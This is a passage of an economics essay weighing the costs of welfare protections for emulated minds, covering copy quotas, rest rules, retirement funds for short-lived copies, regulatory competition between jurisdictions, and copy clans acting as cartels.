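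A quota on running emulations could also shorten workers' lives if nothing forbids deleting them. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds, because an owner can give their hardware to a newer mind that earns more. A quota adds to this pressure by making each permitted place worth far more than the hardware. If a worker costs $10 a day to run and produces $100 of work under the quota, replacing her with somebody 5 percent more productive gains $5 a day. If her wage only equaled the hardware cost, the gain would be 50 cents.

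If permits to run copies can be sold, they go to whoever will pay most, which keeps the most valuable jobs filled. But the extra wages may never reach the workers. Suppose a quota holds the wage at $100 a day, and many capable people would let themselves be copied for $15 a day, including hardware. Lenders and employers will bid up to $85 a day for a permit to run one of these copies. The permit holder collects the $85, and the copy is no better off than she would have been without the quota. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests that some cohesive clans might hold down their own numbers and keep the difference. Other workers would need either a floor or permits of their own that can't be sold.

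**Copy tax.** A tax of $85 a day on each copy would have much the same effect as the permits, except that the government would collect the money. If the government returned the proceeds in equal shares to all emulations, each copy would pay $85 and get $85 back, and the tax would no longer discourage copying. The money has to go to people whose number doesn't rise with copying, such as humans alive when the tax begins. The government could instead tax each new copy once. A one-time charge of $1,000 would add less than three cents a day to the cost of a career of a hundred years at human speed, but it would eliminate nearly all spurs. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, thought that taxing rapid reproduction might leave emulations individually poorer but would encourage them to invest more in fewer offspring.

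Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone creating a mind might first have to set aside a bond large enough to guarantee it an adequate life without further transfers. This could cost little in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubled every month and investments grew as fast, they would return about 2.3 percent a day, so roughly $1,070 would pay a copy $25 a day indefinitely. At a return of 5 percent a year, the same income would take $182,500. But if growth stopped, the $1,070 would last only 43 days, so a prudent regulator would demand much more.

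A bond works well for copies who support themselves. The creator could get the money back if the copy never needed it and so would lose little, which means the bond would prevent few such copies. It would mainly stop people from creating minds they could not afford to support, and a basic income also requires this limit. Bostrom and colleagues would allow some copies without a bond while the world economy grows, as long as the population grows no faster than output. If output doubled every month, the population could grow about 4,000-fold in a year under that rule, so the limit would not be severe.

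### The lives that limits prevent

Hanson's complaint that a floor prevents lives worth living and Hughes's reply that only existing people have rights both apply to every limit on copying. Shulman and Bostrom connect a strict form of Hughes's reply with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". They argue that if we have duties only to people who already exist, we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They expect most people to reject a view with that consequence.

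The forum post that defended unequal benefits points out that Hughes's side doesn't need the strict view. Someone can think that creating happy people is morally neutral and still care about the people who will exist. Hughes says he wants the greatest possible happiness for all the beings who will exist, without any obligation to bring them into existence. The climate argument therefore doesn't refute his position, though it doesn't show that he is right.

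He in turn pressed Hanson with the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small one with excellent lives. Hanson answered that he had never found it repugnant. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he notes that those who see little value in minds living near subsistence must say the same of almost all humans who lived until a few centuries ago.

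Someone who counts every possible life, as Hanson does, could still support some limits. Suppose e is 2 and the law raises wages tenfold, so that one emulation exists in place of a hundred. Suppose also that a life at ten times the hardware cost contains 20 units of well-being. If each life on the lower wage contains 1 unit, the hundred lives contain 100 units and the limit does great harm. If each contains only a tenth of a unit, they contain 10 in total and the limit does good. If those lives are miserable, the limit does good at almost any elasticity. The case for a limit therefore depends heavily on how good life would be at the Malthusian wage. Hanson thinks it would be decent. Bostrom and Shulman write that firms and states may lack a parent's sympathies, so society must regulate reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be adequately good. This supports a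 floor or a bond more directly than a quota, since a quota doesn't regulate how the permitted emulations live.

Limits on copying also frustrate people who already exist, so this objection doesn't depend on the moral standing of possible people. Hanson points out that an emulation who makes many copies has chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents choose the expense of children over leisure. Brin thought that emulations in such a world would consider copying themselves moral and would resent humans who stopped them. Hughes answered in general terms that reproductive rights have to be balanced against other rights, including life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. That balance is easier to strike when the parent leaves the expense to somebody else, whether a public fund or a copy who cannot support herself, than when the copy would be glad to exist and only her competitors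 would lose.

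## How much would the protections cost compared with what the workers produce?

The useful measure of a protection's cost is its share of the cost of an hour's work, and that share doesn't grow with the population. Caplan expects the cost of treating emulations well to climb as their economy grows. The total would, since a rule that costs a dollar per worker costs a trillion dollars when there are a trillion workers. But those workers also produce far more, and a firm deciding whether to obey the rule compares the dollar with what one worker earns for it.

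Even a modest cost could matter, because emulated workers would earn little more than their hardware costs. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The Age of Em* asks whether "near subsistence" means 1 percent above subsistence or 50 percent. A commenter, evidently Hanson, guesses that 10 percent is typical, with variation between individuals. If that is right, workers could pay for a protection that costs 5 percent of subsistence out of their own earnings, though it would take half of their spare income. They could not pay for one that costs 40 percent, so customers would have to pay more or the jobs would disappear.

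In the textbook model where capital earns a third of income, output is inversely proportional to the square of labor costs while the stock of machines stays fixed. By this rough estimate, a protection that adds 1 percent to labor costs reduces output by about 2 percent, and one that adds 43 percent halves it. Nobody has observed an emulation economy, so these figures, like the others below, are illustrations.

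### Rest and leisure

Hughes's cycles rule would reserve 30 percent of an emulation's processing for its own use. An employer who pays for every cycle but can use only 70 percent needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, hours of hardware for each hour of work. This raises the cost of work by 43 percent, less any productivity gained from the reserved time. To offset the increase fully, a worker would have to get 43 percent more done in each working hour.

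For a long-lived worker the true cost is lower and could be zero. Hanson expects such workers to work about twelve hours of each subjective day, so an employer already pays for two hours of hardware per hour of work. If sleep counts toward the 30 percent, the worker already has enough time off and the rule changes nothing. If only waking leisure counts and she sleeps for eight hours, she has four hours of leisure a day but the rule requires 7.2. Cutting her working day to 8.8 hours raises the hardware needed per hour of work by 36 percent. The lost hours come at the end of a long day, when she is probably tired, so her output would fall proportionally less than her hours.

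A spur starts fresh and ends before it tires, so rest does much less for it. A spur that works for an hour would get 26 minutes of leisure, none of which would improve its work. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in tasks that last about one subjective hour, so the full 43 percent would apply to most labor.

For workers on twelve-hour days, Hughes's 50-hour week would cost more than his cycles rule. They work 84 hours a week, and cutting that to 50 raises the hardware needed per hour of work by 68 percent, before counting any gain from rest. A law requiring pay 10 percent above the hardware cost would make the work cost about 10 percent more than if pay only covered the hardware. A ban on inflicting pain requires no hardware, but employers would lose any extra work that pain would have extracted. Hanson puts that loss near zero in jobs that need judgment,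 and Caplan puts it much higher.

### What employers gain from ending copies

Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of work by a factor of two or three. If the law required every copy to go on living at working speed, employers would lose this saving but gain the value of what a continuing worker learns from each task.

An employer could gain still more with Shulman's method of restarting a worker from a snapshot of her at her best, found by saving her state at regular intervals. For a long task, the employer has her learn the background, takes a new snapshot, and starts copies from it for each part of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for anything that takes less than about an hour.

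That estimate overlaps with Hanson's, since both count the hours saved on sleep, so the two factors should not be multiplied. Shulman adds the gap between a person's best hour and her average one. If she gets 50% more done in her best hour, a threefold saving becomes 4.5-fold. He supports this with research on fatigue, including a study of medical errors during extended shifts. Such research is good evidence that exhausted people work badly, but weaker evidence of how far an excellent, well-rested lawyer falls below her own peak on an ordinary morning.

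However, both methods only need the finished copy to stop using the processor, so employers could store it instead of deleting it. A rule that let employers pause or archive spurs but not destroy them would preserve almost all of the saving, though employers would have to cover the cost of storage.

The cost of storing an emulation depends on how expensive its memory is relative to its computing. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) explains that an emulation running half as fast needs half as much computing but the same amount of memory, so below some speed memory becomes the main expense and slowing down further saves very little. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Ghosts Of Em*, which uses Grace's figures, calls this the base speed. Plausible estimates range from one 100-trillionth of human speed to one millionth, with a middle estimate of one 10-billionth.

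The base speed also gives the cost of storing a mind, as a fraction of the cost of running it at human speed. If money invested in an emulation economy doubles every month, then at the highest estimate, storing a one-hour spur forever would cost about 0.1 percent as much as running it for that hour. At the middle estimate, storage would cost one ten-thousandth as much as at the highest.

Shulman thinks the larger benefit of free deletion comes from experiments. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. He expects most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to succeed. He treats the gain from peak-state copying as a one-time multiplier, while gains from experiments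 accumulate. If each generation were 5 percent more productive than the last, 23 generations would match a threefold saving, and later ones would pass it.

Storage is cheap here too. If a million copies each spend a subjective year in an experiment, running them costs a million times as much as running one emulation at human speed for a year. Storing all the failures forever would add at most an eighth of the cost of running that one emulation. A rule that forbids the experiments themselves, because of what the impaired copies go through, would prevent whatever discoveries the experiments would have led to.

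Shulman and Hanson differ on how much firms would gain from experimenting on emulations. Hanson assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganize emulations usefully, and that only a limited set of adjustments will work. He expects the number of workable adjustments to grow slowly during the age of emulations, but perhaps without adding much value. If he is right, the gains from experiments level off early and a ban on the cruelest ones is affordable, whereas on Shulman's view the cost of a ban keeps growing for as long as other firms go on experimenting.

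### Retirement after a career

One unit is the cost of running one emulation at human speed for a calendar year. If cost is proportional to speed, a career of 100 subjective years costs 100 units at any speed, because an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster costs 1,000 times as much per year but finishes in a thousandth of the time. Shulman and Bostrom note that extra speed would become more expensive near the limits of the technology.

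Suppose an employer wants to pay, in advance, for a retirement that never ends. The sum required is

C = s / r

where C is the cost in units, s is the retiree's speed as a fraction of human speed, and r is the yearly rate at which invested money grows. If money doubles every month, r is 12 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 8.3. Endless retirement at human speed then costs about 0.12 units, which is 0.12 percent of the cost of the career. At 5 percent interest a year it costs 20 units, or 20 percent of the career.

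The employer could pay less than 0.12 units by setting the money aside when the worker starts. Her career lasts about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed, and the fund more than doubles in that time.

Workers could also pay for retirement themselves. Reason suggests that an emulation who runs faster might earn more than subsistence and so afford to retire. If a worker earned 10 percent above subsistence, as Hanson guesses, and saved all of the extra for a century, the savings would equal about 10 years of living costs at human speed. That would pay for endless human-speed retirement about 80 times over if investments doubled every month, but would cover only half the cost if they grew 5 percent a year.

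### Retirement after an hour

The same promise made to a spur is extremely expensive relative to what the spur produces, because the spur does so little work. An hour of reading contracts at human speed costs 1/8,766 of a unit, while the promise costs the employer 0.12 units, about 1,000 times as much.

The promise of endless retirement is affordable only if retired workers run slowly. The table gives the cost of that retirement as a multiple or share of what the work cost.

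| Speed in retirement | Century-long career, money doubles monthly | Century-long career, 5 percent a year | One-hour spur, money doubles monthly | One-hour spur, 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.12% | 20% | 1,050 times | 175,000 times |
| A thousandth of human speed | 0.00012% | 0.02% | 1.05 times | 175 times |
| A millionth of human speed | almost nothing | almost nothing | 0.1% | 17.5% |

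Retiring a one-hour spur at a thousandth of human speed costs about as much as its work, even if invested money doubles every month. That would wipe out the spur's advantage over a worker on a twelve-hour day, since both would then cost two hours of hardware time per hour of work. Employers could reduce the burden by using each spur for longer. An eight-hour spur with the same retirement would cost only 13 percent more than one with none.

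At a millionth of human speed, the guarantee adds 0.1 percent, so firms would have little reason to fight it. The Age of Em's *Introduction* says that a spur might end after its task or "perhaps retire to a far slower speed", and retirement is plausible at this cost. A spur that worked for one hour and saved Hanson's 10 percent margin could pay for retirement at about a ten-thousandth of human speed.

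### Storage, energy, land and the end of fast growth

Storage barely affects these figures. If the base speed is as high as a millionth, a retiree running at a millionth of human speed costs twice as much as the table shows, or 0.2 percent of a one-hour spur's work. At the middle estimate, storage adds one part in ten thousand. The estimates assume that processing and memory keep getting cheaper at similar rates. According to a comment on Overcoming Bias, the ratio of their prices was roughly steady for sixty years, but in the two decades before that, processing got cheaper faster than memory. If that happened again and storage became a hundred times more expensive, relative to computing, than the highest estimate, keeping one spur forever would cost about 10 percent of its hour.

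Energy and land are a more serious worry, because competition for both increases as the economy grows. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If hardware rent stays constant while the price of energy and cooling doubles every month, as fast as the fund grows, no fund is big enough to pay for an endless retirement. Even a retirement of two calendar years at human speed costs 1.06 units, nearly nine times the earlier figure, though that is still only about 1 percent of the cost of a century-long career. For a one-hour spur, the same two years of retirement would cost nine times as much as the work if run at a thousandth of human speed, and 0.9 percent as much if run at a millionth.

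This is a pessimistic case. Hanson expects computing to need less and less energy per operation over time, which would lower the cost. He also expects the high rents to be in city centers, so retirees could live somewhere cheaper. If a retirement fund owned its own land and power plants, rising land and energy prices would increase its income as much as its costs.

The weakest assumption is that money doubles every month, which cannot last long. The book's introductory chapters argue that growth must eventually slow until people hardly notice it. But a fund needs fast growth only at the start. Here the return falls to 5 percent a year after some months of doubling.

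| Months of fast growth after the worker retires | Cost of human-speed retirement, as a share of a century-long career | Cost of retirement at a millionth of human speed, as a share of a one-hour spur's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 0.43% | 0.38% |
| 12 | 0.13% | 0.11% |

For a retirement fund, a year of fast growth is almost as good as endless fast growth. Workers who retire just before the growth ends are at risk, because a fund sized for monthly doubling would be empty after 44 days if returns stopped altogether. Its managers could make the money last longer by running the retiree more slowly. At the middle estimate of the base speed, a retiree already running at a millionth of human speed could slow down a further ten-thousandfold before storage became the main cost.

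### Whether retirees would outlast their hosts

Hanson calculates that if the age of emulations lasts two years, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed experiences one minute of it. Grace considers the slowest speeds and writes that, at the middle estimate of the base speed, somebody who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

The guarantee that costs a tenth of a percent therefore gives a one-hour spur about a minute, if its host lasts two years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind which could live long but expects to die young may have an especially strong claim on resources, and a minute does little to meet that claim.

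Still, the minute costs the employer less than four seconds' worth of hardware at today's price, because the fund grows while the retiree waits. At a thousandth of human speed, the retiree gets 17.5 hours for the price of about one. The ratio is the same at both speeds because it depends only on how fast money grows and how long the host survives. If money grows at 5 percent a year, a fund large enough for an endless retirement would cost ten times what the retiree used in two years, and the spur would do better to spend the money at once on more hours at working speed. A law could allow for this by fixing the size of the fund and letting each retiree choose how fast to spend it.

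Hanson gives reasons to think retirees would be safe for as long as the civilization around them is. Workers would expect to retire too, and would have friends who already had. Robbing retirees would also threaten the legal and financial order that everybody else relies on, and he thinks this is a large part of why people today don't rob retirees. However, workers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two calendar years as 2,000 years, and very few human institutions have kept a promise for that long.

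The temptation to break the promise would also depend on how much hardware the retirees occupy. In an economy where one-hour spurs do all the work, every spur retires, and the amount of hardware doubles each month, spurs retired at a thousandth of human speed would take up slightly more than half of all hardware. Workers short of computing power would then gain a great deal by switching them off. At a millionth of human speed, the retirees would take up only about a thousandth of the hardware. Once growth stopped, though, they would accumulate, and after a century even retirees running at a millionth of human speed would need nearly as much hardware as the workers.

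## How would firms and jurisdictions that refuse the protections undercut the rest?

Even a cheap protection costs something, and a rival that openly refuses to provide it saves that money. (Breaking the rule in secret is a separate problem.) The refuser can sell the same work for less, draw workers and employers away from stricter places, and grow faster. Once it is much larger than its rivals, it can also threaten them with force.

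### Selling the same work for less

Suppose two firms review contracts, but only one has to follow Hughes's 30 percent cycles rule, which raises the cost of an hour of work by 43 percent. If labor makes up two-thirds of that firm's costs, it has to charge about 29 percent more, or slightly less if it can replace some labor with machines.

Today, countries with expensive labor laws can keep exporting because their wages or currencies can fall until their goods sell. Emulated workers paid close to subsistence could take only a small cut in real pay.

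The refuser also has to deliver what it sells. Contracts, software and designs cross a border in a fraction of a second. Physical goods take longer, and in an economy that doubles every month, the money tied up in a cargo could have been growing elsewhere. A three-week sea voyage would add about 60 percent to the cost of the goods before freight charges, more than the refuser saved. Two days by air would add only 5 percent. Hanson expects fast emulations to make most physical things locally, because transport even across a city would seem very slow to them.

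### Moving the workers

A firm could keep its customers while moving its emulated workers to a jurisdiction that refuses the protections. An emulation is a file, and Hanson argued in Angle that most emulations would travel over communication lines.

But the file still needs a computer to run on, and the laxer place has a limited number. Suppose computers rent for the same price in two places until one of them adopts Hughes's rule. Employers there now get only 70 percent of a day's work from each computer, so they move staff to the laxer place until computers there rent for 43 percent more than in the stricter one. Moving then gains them nothing. The owners of computers in the stricter place bear part of the cost through lower rent, and the workers who remain keep their leisure.

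That balance lasts only until somebody builds more computers, and they will build them where the rent is higher.

### Growing faster

A place that gets more output from the same hardware can also reinvest more. Suppose a protection lowers the growth rate by a share c, so that c is 0.1 if growth is 10 percent slower. If a rival without the protection starts at the same size, then after the rival's economy has doubled n times, it will be larger by a factor of

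G = 2^(cn)

The table compares two years of monthly doubling with two years of growth at today's rate. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

| How much slower the protected place grows | Rival's lead after 24 monthly doublings | Rival's lead after two years at today's growth |
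|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 147 times as large | 1.8 percent larger |
| 10 percent | 5.3 times as large | 0.6 percent larger |
| 1 percent | 1.2 times as large | 0.06 percent larger |
| 0.12 percent | 2 percent larger | 0.007 percent larger |

The first row corresponds to Hughes's cycles rule, and the last to a fund that keeps a worker running at human speed forever after a century-long career. At today's growth rate, a country that gave up 30 percent of its growth would have an economy about 24 percent smaller than its rival's after thirty years, and over that time it would have several elections in which to reverse the policy. Twenty-four doublings at today's rate would take about 545 years.

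The assumption that a cost lowers growth in proportion is crude. If a third of income goes to ordinary machines, which the cycles rule doesn't touch, the rule slows growth by about 21 percent and the rival ends up 34 times as large instead of 147 times. Extra pay slows growth only if workers spend it, since they could invest it as well as their employer could. The assumption probably understates how much banning experiments on emulations would slow growth, because Shulman expects the gains from experiments to accumulate.

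A place can fall behind in this sense without becoming poor. The economy that ends up 147 times smaller has still grown about 114,000-fold, and its residents could keep pace by investing their savings abroad at the higher return. But its laws would protect only a tiny share of the world's emulated workers, less than 1 percent if the two economies started equal.

Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. He mostly considers countries whose growth speeds up as they get larger. Such a country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output, since otherwise the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country that refuses the protections gets its advantage from its laws, so it can start small. If it began with 1 percent of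 world output and all others grew 30 percent slower, it would pass half after 22 months. If they grew only 10 percent slower, it would have about 5 percent of world output after two years.

Davidson also considers two reasons why a leader might fail to pull away. The first is that no country makes everything it needs. Chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third. Suppose the stricter countries stop selling to the refuser, and only the refuser suffers that loss. If refusing lets it grow at the full rate while they grow 30 percent slower, it makes up the loss in a little over five months. If they grow only 1 percent slower, it needs thirteen years, by which time the age of emulations may be long over. A boycott could therefore deter a government from refusing a protection that slows growth slightly, but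 would do little to deter it from refusing one that slows growth a lot.

The second reason, which Davidson finds more convincing, is that laggards copy technology. Copying would help a strict place import better training methods that other places had discovered through cruel experiments, but it would not help with the cycles rule, because a place that reserves 30 percent of cycles for leisure already knows how to use them for work. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks and spying happen at human speed and so would not keep up with an economy running a hundred times faster. In an emulation economy the spies and engineers could run fast too, which weakens the objection.

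### Shulman's argument

Shulman combined growth and force in a short argument that national protections would not last. His paper is about superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will accept their own deletion for the group's aims. Because they can copy and delete members freely, he expects them to dominate any unregulated market. A government might restrict them at home, but he thinks competition between countries would defeat the restriction. The argument has five steps:

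1. Restrictions of this kind could impose large economic costs on the country that adopts them.
2. Emulation economies might double in weeks, so a country without the restrictions could quickly gain a preponderance of economic and military power.
3. Seeing this, other governments might abandon their restrictions.
4. If they don't, the less regulated country could spread its values as it grows, including by military means.
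5. The outcome is therefore a world made up mostly of superorganisms, unless a world order strong enough to control the competition prevents it. Bostrom calls such an order a singleton.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, that protections raise employers' costs, and this is true of only some protections. A limit on copying, a large share of reserved time or a ban on experiments could be expensive. A rule against destroying copies is cheap, as long as employers may pause or archive them.

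If the cost is large, the second step follows from compounding, provided that fast growth lasts long enough. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for the research organization RAND, suggests some caution about this step. It models competition between two blocs in which AI can do all human work and one bloc has a head start. In about a fifth of the simulation runs, the lead faded. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the leader was at least 100 times richer within twenty years. Sytsma drew the model's uncertain numbers evenly from wide ranges, so these shares are not probabilities.

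The model is more useful for judging when a response still works. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and had the follower step in once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to build more. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the runs where the lead came from reinvesting profits, but in only 6.2 percent of those where the leader's AI also sped up its own improvement. A refuser that grows because its labor is cheaper resembles the first case, unless experiments on emulations let it improve its workers faster and faster. But with equal starting sizes and a 30 percent difference in growth, the refuser would be five times larger in under eight months.

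Governments would probably not all respond as the third step describes. A government losing ground at the rate in the table's first row would have good reason to drop the rule. A government whose rival gained 2 percent in two years would hardly notice the gain among everything else that was changing. A government could also drop only the expensive rules.

Shulman argues that a big enough lead in wealth or technology could let one country disarm the others by force. He also argues that a society of superorganisms might accept losses that would deter any other society. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where the side that strikes first would destroy the other completely but lose 90 percent of its own people in the retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but members of a superorganism would see the losses as no worse than everyday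 deletion, because new copies could soon replace the dead.

The example depends on there being only two powers. If the retaliation also destroys 90 percent of the hardware, the winner needs more than three monthly doublings to recover. A third power that was the winner's equal and stayed out of the war would grow tenfold in that time, leaving the winner a tenth its size. Ordinary emulations could also store archives of themselves far from the fighting, and would then have less to fear if they regard being restored from an archive as survival. Hanson expects poverty to make war more likely and the emulations' age to make it less likely, with fewer small wars but more big ones.

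Military pressure still matters, because a country 147 times larger than its neighbor can apply it without being willing to take huge losses. But the danger comes from the difference in growth, so a protection that barely slows growth gives a rival almost no additional power.

### What holds work in place

A firm can send an emulated worker abroad as a file, but it would still need data centers and power plants there. Sytsma cites estimates that a data center now takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip plant 2.5 to 6.5 years. At those speeds, a strict jurisdiction would keep its industry for years after a laxer one began competing for it.

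The shelter disappears in the economy Hanson describes, which doubles every month, because at least half of its hardware is always less than a month old. If builders sent all new hardware to the laxer place, the stricter one's share would halve every month and fall to a sixty-fourth of its old level in six months. Existing buildings would keep very little production in place. Limited land and power might still hold back a small jurisdiction that refused the protections, since it would run short of both long before a large one did.

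Distance is a more durable obstacle. Emulations can work together in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. Hanson puts the limit at 15 kilometers for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. The limit is inversely proportional to speed, so it is 150 kilometers at 100 times human speed. If a London lawyer running at 1,000 times human speed asks a colleague in New York a question, the reply takes at least 37 subjective seconds, because light takes 37 thousandths of a second to make the round trip.

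That delay would ruin a meeting, but it hardly matters to a spur that reads a contract alone for an hour and sends back its notes. At this speed the hour takes 3.6 seconds of calendar time, and the crossing adds about 1 percent. Distance therefore protects jobs that involve constant conversation. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, but also to interact with one another more than other workers do, so how much work could leave strict places depends on how much of it spurs can do alone.

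### Clusters that a regulator can draw on

Firms that have to be near one another also benefit one another by being close. According to figures Hanson gives in Angle, doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10 percent. He expects most emulations to live in a few enormous cities, or perhaps just one.

If the 10 percent figure held for emulations, a firm that left a large city for a smaller one to avoid a protection would lose output, possibly more than the protection would have cut. To outweigh a rule that cuts output by 1 percent, the protected city would have to be about 8 percent larger than the city without the rule. It would have to be a little over twice as large to outweigh a 10 percent cut, and about thirteen times as large to outweigh a 30 percent cut.

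Economists call the extra income that firms earn from being in the cluster an agglomeration rent. Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, worked out how a government can tax it. Their model has two regions, with all industry already in one of them, the core. Industry stays there as long as

(1 − t)R ≥ 1 − t*

Here t is the core's tax rate, t* is the other region's, and R is the ratio of what a firm earns before tax in the core to what it would earn if it moved out alone. If R is 1.2 and the other region charges 10 percent, the core can charge up to 25 percent without losing any firms. A costly labor protection reduces a firm's earnings much as a tax does, so the same reasoning applies.

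The core's rival could still cut its tax for long enough to lure the whole cluster away. In the model, the core therefore sets its rate just low enough that the rival would not find this worth doing. Baldwin and Krugman compare this to a monopolist who keeps prices down so that nobody enters the market. They also found that from 1965 to 2000, Europe's rich core countries consistently collected corporate tax worth 7 to 10 percent of output, more than Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece, even as trade barriers fell. That is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, though something other than clustering may explain it. In *Tax competition and agglomeration*, Forslid reviewed the few papers then available, which repeatedly found that clustering softens tax competition once the cluster exists.

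The model fits emulations imperfectly. Its rent disappears when trade costs are zero, because a firm can then serve every customer equally well from anywhere. Trade costs are close to zero for work done over a network, except where emulations run so fast that distance matters again. The model also assumes that ordinary workers cannot move. *Race to the top or race to the bottom?* (López-Rodríguez, Martínez-López and Pociña-Sánchez, 2022) describes a family of models in which the rent arises because some regions have more immobile labor than others. Emulated labor is extremely mobile, so it would not keep a cluster in one place.

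Emulations might also find it easier than humans to leave a city together. A person who moves out of a successful city gives up the company of everyone who stays, and it is hard to persuade a million people to move at once. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together and about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages. A thousand clans could plausibly agree to move, and each could start its teams in the new city before closing those in the old one, so the rent would move with them. Too high a tax could empty an emulation city in weeks, and Baldwin and Krugman warn that capital driven out by such a tax may never return.

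### When a protection survives

A cheap enough protection survives without any shelter. Turning the growth formula around, a government that can tolerate a lead of G after n doublings can afford a protection that slows growth by

c = log₂(G) / n

If fast growth lasts for 24 doublings, a government willing to let a rival get 10 percent ahead can slow growth by up to about 0.6 percent, and one willing to let the rival become twice as large can slow it by up to 4 percent. If fast growth ends after six doublings, these limits rise to 2.3 and 17 percent. Retirement funds for long careers would slow growth by much less than any of these limits, as would funds that retire one-hour spurs at a millionth of human speed, but the cycles rule would exceed them all.

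More expensive protections can last only if something keeps the work from leaving. Those who refuse the protections might depend on chips or power that stricter countries control and are willing to withhold. The work might consist of making things for local customers or of constant conversation between fast emulations. Or the protected place might already have a cluster of firms large enough to make up for the cost. Such a cluster can help a government keep its protections, but not a firm acting alone, because a rival in the same place can refuse them and still benefit from the cluster.

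Even a modest agreement between governments can help. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, forcing both regions to adopt a tax rate halfway between their own leaves both worse off. A minimum just below the low-tax region's current rate does not hurt that region, and it lets the region with the industrial cluster charge more, because its rival can no longer threaten a deep cut to lure the cluster away. The equivalent for emulations would be a treaty in which places with weak protections promise only not to weaken them further. Such a treaty would help only if the cluster is already in a place with protections. If the first great emulation city grows up without them, the extra profit firms earn there would work against every government that adopts protections later, since firms would have to give up the best location in the world to comply.

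## Could copy clans protect their own members?

If the first great emulation city develops without protective laws, its workers might still protect one another. Every emulated worker belongs to a copy clan, and Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin. He therefore expects clans to act as units when they raise money, accept legal liability, take sides in politics and bargain over wages.

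Members of a clan remember the same childhood, so each can guess what another would do in a given situation. An emulation can also watch older copies who hold the same job and see roughly how her own life will go. Hanson expects competition to favor personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves.

Hanson was less sure about trust in his 1994 essay, where he wrote that some copy families might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and guessed that somebody with a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in her values. Copies who have worked apart for fifty years have had far more time to do this than spurs an hour old.

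### The powers a clan would need

A clan that wanted to protect its members would have to control when anyone copies them, because each new copy competes with the others. It would also have to hold its members' saved files, since anyone with a file can start a rival workforce. It could contractually require employers to return each spur's final state instead of deleting it. And it would need a share of members' wages to pay for training and retirement.

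In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a contract between a clan and its members. The clan pays for a member's training and marketing, and she may make a copy to fill a job only if the copy hands over a fraction of its wage. No copy can then accept a job that pays only the hardware cost.

A clan's retirement fund has a weakness that a national one doesn't. If a new technology makes contract lawyers obsolete, every member of a clan of contract lawyers has to retire at once, and nobody is left to pay in. The fund would have to own assets outside the clan's trade.

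Voting is awkward too, because a faction could win by copying itself. Hanson suggests that clans might govern themselves through decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of each option. He expects competitive clans to use these markets to promote profit or long-term influence, which are not the same as the members' welfare.

### How far a clan can hold up its wage

A clan that limits its copies to keep its wage high acts as a cartel, a group of sellers who raise the price by selling less. Suppose hardware costs $10 a day per copy and one clan has a skill nobody else can supply. If the elasticity of demand for its labor, e, is greater than 1, the clan earns the most after hardware costs when its wage is e/(e − 1) times the hardware cost. With an elasticity of 2, it charges $20 and runs a quarter as many copies as it would at $10. With an elasticity of 3, it charges $15 and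 runs about 30 percent as many.

Usually some other clan can do the same work less well. If that clan accepts the hardware cost, h, and gets a fraction q as much done per hour, customers will pay the better clan no more than h/q. Its best wage is therefore

w = h × min( e/(e − 1), 1/q )

| Best rival's output per hour, compared with the clan's | Highest useful wage if e is 2 | Highest useful wage if e is 3 |
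|---|---|---|
| The same | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 97 percent | $10.31 | $10.31 |
| 70 percent | $14.29 | $14.29 |
| 60 percent | $16.67 | $15.00 |
| No rival | $20.00 | $15.00 |

In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimated how close the best clan's nearest rival would be. If ability follows a bell curve and wages vary as they do now, the best of ten billion people at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best. That lead would let the best clan take about 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day. Hanson thinks this estimate is too low. If the gaps between clans were like the 10 percent gaps in wealth between the richest people alive, the best clan could take about an hour of extra leisure.

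A 3 percent lead would easily fund retirement at human speed after a century-long career, as long as invested money doubles every month. It would not be nearly enough for Hughes's rule, which reserves 30 percent of each worker's cycles. That would require the best rival to be at most 70 percent as productive.

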